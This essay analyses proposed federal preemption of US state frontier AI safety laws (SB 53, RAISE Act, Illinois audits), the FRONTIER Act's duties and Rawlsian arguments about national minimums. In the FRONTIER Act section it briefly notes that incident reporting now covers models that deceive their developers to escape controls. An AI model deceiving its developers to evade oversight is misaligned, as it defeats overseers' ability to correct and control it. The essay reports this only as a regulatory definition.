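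Strumpf compares local experiments with those of a central government that must use one policy everywhere. In his model, the central government experiments more when a policy is likely to work about equally well in every place. Frontier safety looks like such a case. If the duty to publish a safety framework leads a company to catch a dangerous capability, people in Ohio benefit as much as people in California. This is a problem for defenders of the states, because it means free-riding should be worst for the laws now in dispute. But Strumpf finds that local governments may experiment more when there are several new policies to choose from, because his central government can test only one at a time. Legislators have several for AI, including disclosure, audits and liability. His model also assumes that the central government tries to maximize the welfare of its two regions, while Congress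 has not yet tried any frontier safety policy.

There is some direct evidence that elections affect governors' willingness to experiment. In *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann studied state policies around the American welfare reform of 1996. Governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking reelection, as one would expect from Rose-Ackerman's argument. However, governors with strong electoral support experimented less than those with little. The frontier laws don't settle the question, since term limits kept Newsom from running again when he signed SB 53, but Hochul and Pritzker signed their laws while seeking new terms.

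Defenders can reply that states do experiment, whatever the models predict. They do so partly because national advocacy groups cover much of the cost, writing model bills and paying for research that a part-time legislature could not afford. After Republicans won full control of Iowa's government in 2016, for instance, the state rewrote its rules for public sector unions, borrowing heavily from a proposal by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. States can therefore still serve as laboratories, though the experiments may be designed in Washington and offered to whichever state will take them.

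Callander and Harstad suggest another way to get more experiments, though it gives the federal government a larger role than most defenders of state power would like. If districts expect the central government eventually to impose one policy on everyone, each has a reason to develop a successful policy that might be chosen, as in a tournament. Some district may then have to give up the policy it prefers, but the prospect of uniformity can improve what districts try beforehand. Applied to AI, the model favors letting several state laws run and then building a federal standard from whatever worked. A moratorium with no standard would not give states this incentive. A federal ceiling enacted in 2027 would come too early to use evidence from Illinois, whose audit requirement would not yet have begun.

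### Limits on the right to differ

A more serious objection comes from the history of state power. Before the Civil War, Senator Stephen Douglas argued that states and territories should decide for themselves whether to allow slavery. He presented this as neutrality, but it let local majorities keep other people as property. James Madison had already argued in the *Federalist Papers* that an oppressive majority forms more easily in a small political unit than in a large one. The Stanford Encyclopedia accordingly lists a central government's ability to protect minorities from their own state among the reasons for federalism. This protection works only if the central government is less likely than the state to abuse its power.

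Defenders usually answer that people can leave an oppressive state. Kreimer observes in *Federalism and Freedom* that this works only if people have a right to travel to another state and their old state cannot punish them across the border. Both protections are limits that federal law places on states. More recent critics see problems beyond individual rights. According to Michener's review, posted by the Cato Institute, Jake Grumbach's *Laboratories against Democracy* tested popular claims for federalism against evidence and found them poorly supported. Grumbach finds signs that federalism has contributed to democratic decline as national politics and party polarization have taken over the states.

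Most of the defenders discussed here accept that the right to differ has limits. Oxford Political Review's *Union Without Uniformity* (2026) defends federalism as a way to hold a diverse country together, but argues that it fails in the case of slavery, which contradicted the equality on which the Union rested. It also warns against treating every controversy as if it involved a fundamental right, because that would demand one national answer to everything. People disagree about which questions are fundamental, a problem that John Rawls's theory of political liberalism addresses. But neither a duty to publish a safety framework nor a state's decision not to impose one is comparable to slavery. Any reason to forbid states to differ on frontier AI has to come from the costs or dangers that one state's choice creates for others.

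Gerken responds to this history by giving up the idea that states have a protected sphere of their own. Her overview of recent scholarship, *Federalism as the New Nationalism* (2014), describes a federalism without state sovereignty, in which states serve national politics and the national majority can make the final decision. On this view, Congress may override SB 53. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken object to accidental preemption, where a court finds that a federal statute displaces a state law that Congress never considered. A narrower preemption doctrine would make Congress engage directly with the state policies it wanted to end.

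## The case for replacing state safety laws with an equivalent federal law

Some people who oppose a broad moratorium propose one-to-one preemption, in which a federal act displaces state AI laws only on the subjects where the act sets its own duties. A federal duty to publish a safety framework would replace California's, for example, while California's laws on chatbots and hiring tools would stay in force. Supporters agree with Obernolte's remark that Congress can't preempt something with nothing, and add that the federal rule must protect the public at least as well as the state rules it displaces. Obernolte and Trahan wrote two texts in 2026 that try to replace state rules with federal ones in this way, and the second comes much closer to doing so.

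### Why a federal law, and at what price

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But he concludes that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it preempts too much state law.

His case for a federal law begins with the government's capacity to regulate. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, someone will have to write and enforce detailed rules, and only the federal government has the staff, expertise and constitutional role to manage security projects on that scale. An agency can't build this capacity in a matter of months, so Congress should start now.

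Bullock's main example is auditing. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and requires auditors to be competent, but it gives no state agency explicit power to define those phrases. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by causing developers as little trouble as possible, restrained only by the uncertain threat of a lawsuit after a disaster. A federal agency with rulemaking power could set minimum requirements for audits, forbid conflicts of interest and revoke bad auditors' licenses.

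Bullock sees a similar weakness in state disclosure rules. Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in cursory, general terms, and Bullock thinks California has no realistic way to demand more. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum quality standards for these documents. New York has given its financial regulator some power to write rules under the RAISE Act, but Bullock doubts that a state financial agency could regulate California software companies as precisely as the Commerce Department could.

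This compares what states can do now with what a well-run federal agency could do later. Bullock acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns, but replies that it would still help to have the legal powers in place before an administration decides to use them.

The second part of Bullock's case is about what happens if Congress does nothing. His example is the June 2026 export control order against Anthropic, which in practice forced the company to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public altogether. He leaves open whether the danger justified the order, but objects that officials improvised, using powers designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process. He expects more improvised orders until Congress creates a proper procedure.

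Both arguments support a federal law, but neither shows that it has to stop states from setting stricter rules. The reason for preemption is political. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Trahan accepted broad preemption, and in exchange Obernolte accepted federal duties that the 2025 moratorium had lacked. Bullock would accept a narrower trade, which he would call "a very reasonable compromise", if Congress replaced state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting with robust federal rules on the same subjects.

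He objects to broader preemption mostly because it would block laws that states have not yet passed. He regards the three frontier laws as a foundation, and expects states to enact stronger ones between 2027 and 2029 as the dangers become harder to deny. Because Congress rarely passes AI laws, a federal framework that was good enough in 2026 could remain the only one long after it had become inadequate. This argument depends on a prediction about state legislatures, and people who expect the next state laws to be clumsy will see the three-year pause as a benefit.

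### What the June draft would have displaced

Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act on June 4 as a discussion draft, which they had not yet introduced as a bill. They invited experts and the public to help improve it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Its 45 sections covered subjects from cybersecurity to AI lessons in schools. It required frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo regular checks by licensed outside organizations. It also authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would have run the system.

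In return, for three years states could not establish, keep or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it. That included choosing training objectives, changing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and deciding whether the model was safe enough to release. The ban was not limited to frontier models or catastrophic risks.

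Under the draft's three exceptions, states could still enforce laws of general applicability, use any authority the draft gave them, and regulate what happens after deployment, such as how a company offers an AI product to the public.

Much of the draft's effect would have depended on the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption statute uses. Bullock thinks it would displace less state law than "relating to" but more than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal law on spam email. Judges applying the spam law look at whether the state statute names the forbidden subject, whereas under the draft they might look at what the state law does in practice.

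Bullock bases this reading partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the 2012 Supreme Court decision on California's slaughterhouse rules. California had barred slaughterhouses from processing pigs that could not walk and banned the sale of their meat. The law's defenders argued that the sales ban fell outside the federal clause against additional requirements because it applied to meat after the slaughterhouse had finished its work. The Court disagreed, holding that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", since a business that cannot sell the meat has to change how it treats the animal. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a state could impose any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that disobeyed. An AI developer could make the same argument against a state that banned chatbots because it disapproved of how they were trained.

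The comparison is imperfect because the meat inspection statute has broader preemption language and the draft expressly protected rules on post-deployment activities. Bullock accepts that these differences would save some state laws. *US Federal*, by the law firm DLA Piper, goes further and concludes that laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots would be unaffected. With no precedent on the phrase, companies and states would probably have spent much of the three years litigating it.

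The draft would have overridden some state laws without replacing them. ArcaMax, a news site, reported that a document from Trahan's office listed two California laws that would lose force at least in part: AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942, which has a section on watermarking AI content. By contrast, the document described the frontier laws as "federalized", which suggests that Congress would not have replaced the other two. Bullock adds that the draft would almost certainly have displaced parts of a Texas law, including its ban on developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. He thinks it makes little political sense to fight child safety advocates over a bill that offers nothing on child safety.

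### The FRONTIER Act

Groups representing industry, civil society and labor soon opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. Whitford (2026) reported in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* that the new bill took account of criticism that the draft's preemption was too broad.

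Section 9 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: the disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. It does not generally ban states from regulating AI development. A savings clause protects generally applicable laws, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and a state's rules for its own purchase and use of AI. Rules on use lose that protection if they impose duties on developers about training or release.

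The federal duties increase with the size of the developer, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
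| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Retain a federally licensed organization that reports at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

The annual audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The licensed organization has a harder job. Under the bill, it must judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

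Several of these duties are stronger than those in the June draft. The draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, while the new bill sets a 72-hour deadline, as New York and Illinois do. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft's definition of an incident left out models that deceive their developers to escape controls. The new bill includes such deception if it shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

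Breaking the disclosure or verification rules can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. But the bill sets no specific penalty for a developer that fails to fix a weakness the licensed organization has found. Bullock had raised a similar problem with the draft. A new under secretary of commerce must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which may help address this gap. Section 8 also lets the commerce secretary intervene directly if the danger is imminent.

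Section 8 lets the secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the secretary must make new findings to renew it. The company can demand a hearing and then challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

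This partly answers Bullock's complaint about improvisation. No federal official, including the president, could use any other route to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the limit depends on the official's stated reason, so an administration that cited foreign spying instead might still be able to use export controls.

States would no longer write the rules on these three subjects, but their attorneys general could help enforce the federal ones. Attorneys general who opted in would receive incident and audit reports and could sue developers under the federal act for penalties or court orders. They would have to notify the federal government, usually before filing, and a federal suit over the same violations would block or suspend theirs.

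### Four state laws under the two texts

California's SB 53 is the easiest to classify. The June draft would have suspended SB 53's main duties for three years, because they concern how a company tests a model and decides whether to release it. The FRONTIER Act would indefinitely displace SB 53's duties on frameworks, model reports and incident reports. The word "new" in the bill leaves some doubt, because if it means duties that a state creates after the federal act, SB 53 would survive. But the bill also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. SB 53's protections for whistleblowers would probably survive, because section 9 covers reports by developers, not by their employees.

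The June draft counts training as development, and Trahan's office accepted that the draft would preempt AB 2013. The FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules on training disclosures only if the disclosures relate to catastrophic risk. AB 2013 requires a general summary of the data used to train a model, which has little to do with weapons or loss of control, so the law should remain in force under that act.

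Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act is one of many state laws meant to protect children who use chatbots. It regulates the companies that operate chatbots, which would help it survive under the June draft. But Bullock thinks a court might still have struck it down if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train their models. The FRONTIER Act removes most of that doubt because child safety is not among its covered subjects and its savings clause protects laws on harm to minors.

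Colorado's SB 26-189 replaced the state's earlier law on algorithmic discrimination with lighter requirements. Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly have preempted the new law. Colorado could have defended any duties on businesses that use an AI tool, but would have had more trouble defending duties on the developer before release. The FRONTIER Act probably would not preempt the law, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover unfair decisions about individuals.

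The June draft would have displaced three of the four laws, and perhaps all of them. The FRONTIER Act would displace most of one, which is close to what Bullock asked for.

### Objections to the narrower bill

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy nonprofit, welcomed some of the changes but objected to the preemption clause. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that states would lose their authority immediately, while the market for licensed private verification would take years to develop.

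The bill's deadlines would leave such gaps, the worst of them in the requirement to publish a framework. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California would immediately lose the power to enforce its framework requirement, but large developers would have until March 1, 2028, to publish a framework under federal law. Companies might leave their existing frameworks online, but no government could make them do so. The Commerce Department would have until late August 2027 to set up a channel for incident reports. The gap in auditing would be shorter, because Illinois's audit requirement begins in January 2028 and the first federal compliance audits would be due two months later. The more demanding checks by licensed organizations would start a year after the department licensed an organization with room for clients. Congress could close these gaps by delaying preemption on each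 subject until the matching federal duty applied, much as the federal chemicals statute ties some preemption to action by the federal regulator.

ARI also objects that the clause has no expiration date. The June draft restricted states more broadly but for only three years. The FRONTIER Act's narrower restriction would last until Congress repealed it, which makes Bullock's worry about outdated federal rules more serious on those three subjects. A permanent rule does, however, give companies more certainty than one that expires after a few years.

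ARI's third concern is that loose drafting could extend the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. Section 9 defines a developer as almost any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, whatever its size. It also covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the failure of a safety measure, without requiring that the incident involve a frontier model or a catastrophic risk. Suppose a state required companies that make diagnostic AI to report when a safeguard failed and a patient was misdiagnosed. A company could argue that section 9 forbids the requirement, even though no federal duty to report the failure would replace it. The state would answer that the provision's heading refers to frontier AI, and the state might win. Amending the provision to cover only catastrophic risks from frontier models would be safer than relying on the heading.

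The broad definition of a developer creates another gap. A company that trains a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations would have no duties under the bill, and no state could make it disclose how it manages catastrophic risk. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so this gap could become important. The under secretary may raise the federal threshold but cannot lower it. On these subjects, the bill is a one-to-one replacement for state law only for the companies it regulates.

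The federal system has two further problems. The bill shields licensed verification organizations from lawsuits over catastrophes under both state and federal law, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Bullock saw the threat of a lawsuit as the last restraint on a lax auditor in Illinois. Under the federal bill, restraining lax auditors would depend almost entirely on how strictly the Commerce Department granted and revoked licenses. The bill also omits the draft's $100 million a year for the federal center, and its fees would pay only for the registration system. Congress could fund the center separately, but the argument from federal capacity is weak until it does.

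The sponsors have answered the complaint about breadth most directly. In the announcement *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said that advice from researchers and civil society had produced a more targeted bill. Trahan said it gave developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, conceded that the bill was "not perfect" and only a first step, but argued that Congress needed one that could pass. Neither the announcement nor the official summary explains why preemption should begin before the federal duties do.

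People who want uniform rules also have reason to dislike the bill, because Section 9 does not expressly stop a state from banning the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, or from making developers pay for the harm their models cause. Developers could argue that such a law conflicts with the federal scheme, as Honda successfully did over airbags. But a state that could no longer require disclosure might turn to these more demanding rules.

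### Where the bills stand in early December 2026

The FRONTIER Act has not become law, and the Great American AI Act is still a draft. The House referred H.R. 9925 to its energy and science committees the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker LegiScan listed no further action as of early September (*US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

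Senators were working on a proposal that would ask more of developers than the FRONTIER Act. Stan (2026) reported that month, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, a general legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, which the FRONTIER Act does not impose. Their draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Whether it would be a fair exchange for the states depends on how many of their laws it would override.

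In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but saw no quick path to a law. By the end of September, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was one on electricity costs.

The annual defense bill, which House leaders tried to use for preemption in 2025, is still before Congress. The December 8 text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, none devoted to AI regulation, though a preemption clause could still appear in the division for "Other Matters". H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first. If it expires, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic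 majority.

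## What Rawls's political liberalism implies about differing rules

John Rawls (1921–2002), an American political philosopher, asked how people who disagree deeply about religion and morality can accept the same laws as legitimate. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) described an ideal society whose members all held the same liberal philosophy. He later decided that no free society could be like that, and in *Political Liberalism* (1993) he published a second theory that treats disagreement as permanent. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) reworked that theory. Rawls called the essay by far the best statement of his view in a 1998 letter, printed in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (2005).

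Rawls offers a way to tell which questions are too fundamental for states to answer differently. He did not write about AI, so the applications to AI laws below are inferences from his work, and other readers of Rawls could reach different conclusions.

### Why reasonable people disagree

People who live under free institutions come to hold different religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. Rawls thinks they always will, and calls this reasonable pluralism. "Reasonable" here describes people's attitude to one another. Reasonable people offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to those terms if others do, even when they could gain by breaking them. Only force could bring everyone to a single doctrine. Rawls notes that the religious unity of medieval Europe depended on the Inquisition, and he thinks a society united around the liberal philosophy of Immanuel Kant or John Stuart Mill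 would also need state coercion.

Rawls explains the disagreement by what he calls the burdens of judgment, the ordinary obstacles to agreement among people who reason honestly. Evidence is often complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Concepts are vague in borderline cases. People also assess evidence in light of their whole experience of life, which differs a great deal in a modern society. There may be good moral reasons on both sides, and no set of institutions can realize every value at once. There may still be a right answer, but someone can miss it without being stupid, dishonest or selfish.

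Rawls says political conflict can come from irreconcilable doctrines, from differences of social position such as class or race, or from the burdens of judgment. He designed political liberalism mainly for conflicts of doctrine, and the dispute over AI safety laws is mostly not doctrinal. A Baptist and an atheist may both favor strict rules for frontier models, while two atheists may disagree about them because only one thinks a model could soon help someone build a biological weapon. Developers and startups also have money at stake. Rawls's account of legitimacy still applies to such disputes, but he promises less agreement on them. He thinks honest differences of judgment will always remain and will limit how much people can agree on.

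### What makes a law legitimate

Rawls judges the use of state power by the liberal principle of legitimacy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* quotes it, political power is fully proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, may reasonably be expected to endorse. The principle rests on what Rawls calls the criterion of reciprocity: people who propose terms of cooperation must think it at least reasonable for others to accept those terms freely, without being dominated or manipulated. His example of someone who fails this criterion is the Protestant reformer John Calvin, who wanted to burn Michael Servetus for heresy. Servetus could understand Calvin's reasons, but nobody could expect him to accept them as a free and equal citizen.

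In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls divides constitutional essentials into the general structure of government, including the powers of the legislature, the executive and the courts, and equal basic rights, such as the vote and freedom of conscience. He adds "matters of basic justice", which concern economic and social opportunity. He leaves most other questions, including much tax law and the statutes that control pollution, to ordinary legislation. A single subject can include both essentials and other matters. For example, Rawls counts a social minimum that meets everyone's basic needs as an essential, but not his own more demanding principle that economic inequalities must benefit the worst off.

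On fundamental questions, officials and candidates should follow public reason, which means justifying their positions by values and evidence that other citizens could reasonably accept. Voters should think of themselves as legislators and do the same. Churches, universities and newspapers have no such duty. People may make religious arguments in politics at any time, provided that they offer sufficient public reasons in due course. Public reason applies more weakly, if at all, to less momentous questions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia.

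In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) also limited the evidence public reason can use to common sense and uncontroversial scientific methods and conclusions. He distrusted elaborate theoretical calculations in politics because people who stand to lose by them can't check the results and will suspect the motives of whoever did the calculations.

This standard is a problem for both sides of the AI dispute. Some supporters of safety laws rely on numerical estimates of the chance that AI will kill millions of people, and some opponents rely on predictions that state rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. Neither kind of claim is settled science. Citizens can more easily check what a model did in a documented test, or whether a developer kept a promise in its published safety framework. Disclosure duties would give them more evidence of this sort, which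 is a reason to support those duties even if people disagree about how likely a disaster is.

### From truce to overlapping consensus

Rawls also asked why people would go on obeying laws they had voted against. The weakest basis for obeying is a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. His example is toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when either side would have imposed its own faith if it could.

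In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls added an intermediate stage, the constitutional consensus. People at this stage accept democratic procedures and some basic political rights on principle, and would not abandon them merely because they had become stronger. But they agree on little beyond the procedures and still dispute exactly what the rights include. In an overlapping consensus, they agree on a fuller conception of justice that covers society's main institutions, and they each accept it for their own moral reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with the Second Vatican Council's declaration on religious freedom, which based that freedom on human dignity as known through revelation and reason. A Muslim or an atheist could defend the same freedom on other grounds.

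The move from one stage to the next takes generations. Most people have not worked out how their religion or philosophy bears on the constitution, so they can accept liberal institutions without deriving them from anything deeper. If the institutions work, people come to trust them. Rawls thinks many people who later notice a conflict between the institutions and their doctrine will adjust the doctrine rather than reject the institutions. Democratic competition also helps, because a group that needs a majority has to persuade outsiders with arguments they can accept. Disputes over the meaning of constitutional rights then push all sides to develop broader principles.

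An overlapping consensus, for Rawls, is agreement on a conception of justice, not on a particular policy. If a libertarian, a bishop and a union leader all supported incident reporting for different reasons, they would have a useful coalition but not an overlapping consensus. The bargain between Obernolte and Trahan is more like a modus vivendi. A follower of Rawls need not object to it for that reason, because Rawls allows that converging interests may often settle matters within a constitutional framework, so long as citizens honor the framework itself on moral grounds.

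### Overlapping consensus in writing about AI

Philosophers have applied these ideas to AI, mainly to the question of which values AI systems should follow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued that because people hold different moral beliefs, the task is to find fair principles they can endorse despite those differences, rather than to identify the true moral theory and build it into machines. One route he considered was an overlapping consensus, with human rights as the leading candidate for its content. He also considered Rawls's earlier device of choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society, and methods of combining people's views by voting.

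In his 2022 essay *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel argued that AI increasingly shapes what Rawls called the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. He concluded that AI has to meet standards of justice that do not apply to most private products. He put more weight on procedure in a 2025 article with Geoff Keeling, *A matter of principle?*, which argues that AI systems should follow principles that come out of fair processes, because developers owe a justification to everyone the systems affect.

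Gabriel asks how an AI system should behave among people who disagree, and a good answer would not settle whether Congress or the Illinois legislature should enforce it. But his work does support one step in the argument for shared rules. If AI shapes the basic structure, at least some rules about it may concern basic justice and not just ordinary regulation. This leaves open whether the frontier laws are among those rules.

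### Protection from catastrophe as a shared minimum

One could argue from Rawls that every American should have the same minimum protection against AI catastrophes. The basic liberties include the integrity of the person, and people killed by an engineered pandemic can't exercise any liberty. Rawls treats the social minimum as a constitutional essential largely because people whose basic needs go unmet can't use their rights effectively. Protection from mass death seems to qualify for the same reason.

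If protection from catastrophe does qualify as a constitutional essential, it should not depend on where someone lives. In his 1858 debates with Stephen Douglas, Abraham Lincoln rejected Douglas's view that local majorities should decide on slavery. Rawls sides with Lincoln and calls Douglas's position unreasonable, because rejecting slavery secures the equal basic liberties, which are a constitutional essential. By the same logic, a resident of Ohio would have as strong a claim to protection from catastrophe as a resident of California, whatever the Ohio legislature thought.

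This argument leads to floor preemption. It counts heavily against the 2025 moratorium, which set no national minimum. But it doesn't support a ceiling, since a state that exceeds the minimum deprives nobody of it.

The argument may apply too broadly, since polluted air and unsafe cars also kill people, yet Rawls left pollution control to ordinary legislation. The thresholds in the frontier laws make the problem worse. A plane crash can exceed Illinois's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, and few people regard aviation safety rules as constitutional essentials. A defender could limit the argument to disasters that would threaten the constitutional order, such as a pandemic that killed millions. That version is more convincing, but it covers only the most extreme harms that the state laws address.

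Rawls also did not think that the scale of a danger puts a question beyond political argument. He lists policy on the use of nuclear weapons among the controversial issues that "cannot be removed from politics", in contrast to slavery, which a just constitution takes off the agenda. The nuclear example therefore weakens the claim that catastrophic risk is a settled essential. It does not show that each state should set its own policy, because citizens can argue indefinitely about a question that only the national government may decide.

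### Reasonable disagreement about how to provide it

People who agree that everyone deserves protection may still disagree about how much risk to accept and which duties would reduce it. The burdens of judgment are heavy on these questions because the technology is new and the worst outcomes have not happened. One could conclude that a state can legitimately have either strict rules or few rules.

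Rawls's own method supports much of this. He thinks reasonable conceptions of justice often lead to different policies, and that people who share one conception may still apply it differently. For example, a constitution that separates church and state may leave open whether church schools can receive public money. On women's equality, he insists that a democracy must either equalize the burden of raising children or compensate women for it, but says that how best to do so in particular conditions "is not for political philosophy to decide".

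Variation can also improve public argument. In the 1780s Patrick Henry proposed that Virginia pay teachers of Christianity, arguing that religion kept the peace. James Madison opposed him, and Rawls notes that Madison knew colonies without an established church, notably Pennsylvania, had prospered. If every colony had had an established church, Madison would have lacked that evidence. A national ceiling on AI rules would similarly leave later legislators with less to compare.

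Rawls's burdens of judgment explain why neither side in a dispute is unreasonable, but not why the dispute should be settled state by state. People in Illinois also disagree with one another about AI, and the losing side there has to live under the majority's law. If reasonable disagreement does not make Illinois's law illegitimate, it would not make a national law illegitimate either. Supporters of state variation therefore need a further premise, such as Gerken's case for dissent through lawmaking or Levy's case for a counterweight to central power.

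Reciprocity also sets a limit, because it requires lawmakers to consider whether the people subject to a rule could reasonably accept it. If California's law governs a model used in Ohio, or if Ohio's lack of a law exposes Californians to danger, the people affected have a complaint about a decision they had no vote in. Their complaint is stronger when these spillovers are larger.

### Legitimate but mistaken acts of Congress

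A follower of Rawls could ask who has the authority to set AI rules rather than which rules are best. Rawls ‌treats the structure of government as a constitutional essential, so the division of power between Congress and the states is arguably one too, although he does not develop the point. In *Political Liberalism* he says that such structures can reasonably take different forms, as presidential and parliamentary systems do. But he thinks that once a country has settled on a structure, it should change it only when experience shows that justice or the general good requires it, not to help whichever party is currently stronger.

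The U.S. Constitution already lets Congress displace state law on subjects within its powers. An act preempting state AI laws would therefore use the existing division of power rather than change it, and it would be legitimate even if unwise. Rawls holds that when officials and citizens follow public reason, the majority's decision binds everyone, even those who think it wrong. In his example, Roman Catholics who lose a vote on abortion may keep arguing for a different law but may not resist the existing one by force. Illinois officials who lost a fight over preemption could likewise campaign for repeal, but they would have to stop enforcing the preempted parts of their state's law.

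The claim applies to state laws too. Until Congress acts, SB 53 is legitimate law in California, and a developer that considers it foolish still has to comply. A president could not use the claim to justify displacing state laws by executive order, at least without a statute authorizing it, because the legitimacy comes from a vote of the people's representatives.

Rawls attaches a demanding condition, that officials vote sincerely for what they consider the most reasonable balance of political values. He complains that campaign contributions from corporations and other organized interests distort public deliberation, and he wants politics free from "the curse of money". AI companies have lobbied on preemption, and a member of Congress who voted for it only to please donors would not meet his condition. The 2025 moratorium was not a good example of deliberation either, since the House passed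 it inside a huge budget bill. But no real legislature fully meets Rawls's ideal, and if every failure released states from their obligations, hardly any federal law would bind them. It seems better to treat the condition as a matter of degree.

Even where the condition holds, the argument covers only how states should respond to a federal statute, not whether Congress should pass one.

### Mandatory audits as a test

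Suppose a state next to Illinois decides not to require outside audits, and Congress is considering whether to require them everywhere, forbid them or leave the matter alone.

If protection from catastrophe is a constitutional essential, Congress has to secure it, but audits are only one way to do so. Similarly, a country can guarantee everyone's basic needs without its constitution settling whether to provide cash or food. To make audits part of the national minimum, supporters would have to show that nothing else gives adequate protection. They might show this if developers' own reports proved unreliable and government inspectors could not check them. That evidence does not yet exist, so the constitutional essential does not require a national audit mandate. It does give Congress a strong reason not to forbid state audits unless some other check takes their place.

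The burdens of judgment affect almost every part of the audit question. Nobody has results from a legally required audit of a frontier developer's catastrophic risk controls. People who agree that safety and speed both matter will differ on whether a small reduction in the chance of disaster is worth a month's delay. Illinois's phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" is vague because the field has hardly any such standards. Experience also shapes people's judgments. A former bank examiner may trust outside inspection, while an engineer who has sat through useless compliance reviews may expect another one. Illinois and its neighbor could both be acting reasonably, and this describes the current dispute better than the claim that audits are essential.

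Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, which would replace Illinois's audits with federal ones. Illinois legislators might think the federal audits weaker and still be obliged to accept them. The obligation would remain even if Congress displaced the state's audits without replacing them, as long as the process was fair and the act did not violate a constitutional essential. Whether it violated one would depend on whether the other protections were adequate.

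These arguments are compatible because they concern different questions: what everyone is owed, who may reasonably disagree about how to provide it, and whose decision binds. Together they support a national minimum, allow stricter state rules, and imply that states must obey if Congress chooses a ceiling. Rawls's theory permits a ceiling on audits but gives no positive reason for one, which would have to come from evidence about the costs of differing rules or their effects on other states.

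### Does the theory fit a federation?

Rawls simplified his theory by imagining a closed society with a single set of basic institutions, which people enter at birth and leave at death. American states are not closed in this way. Someone who dislikes Illinois law can move to Indiana, and AI models, money and the effects of a disaster cross state lines. Rawls says little about federal systems. In one of his few remarks about state politics, he says in passing that the questions that state and local voters decide directly are "rarely fundamental".

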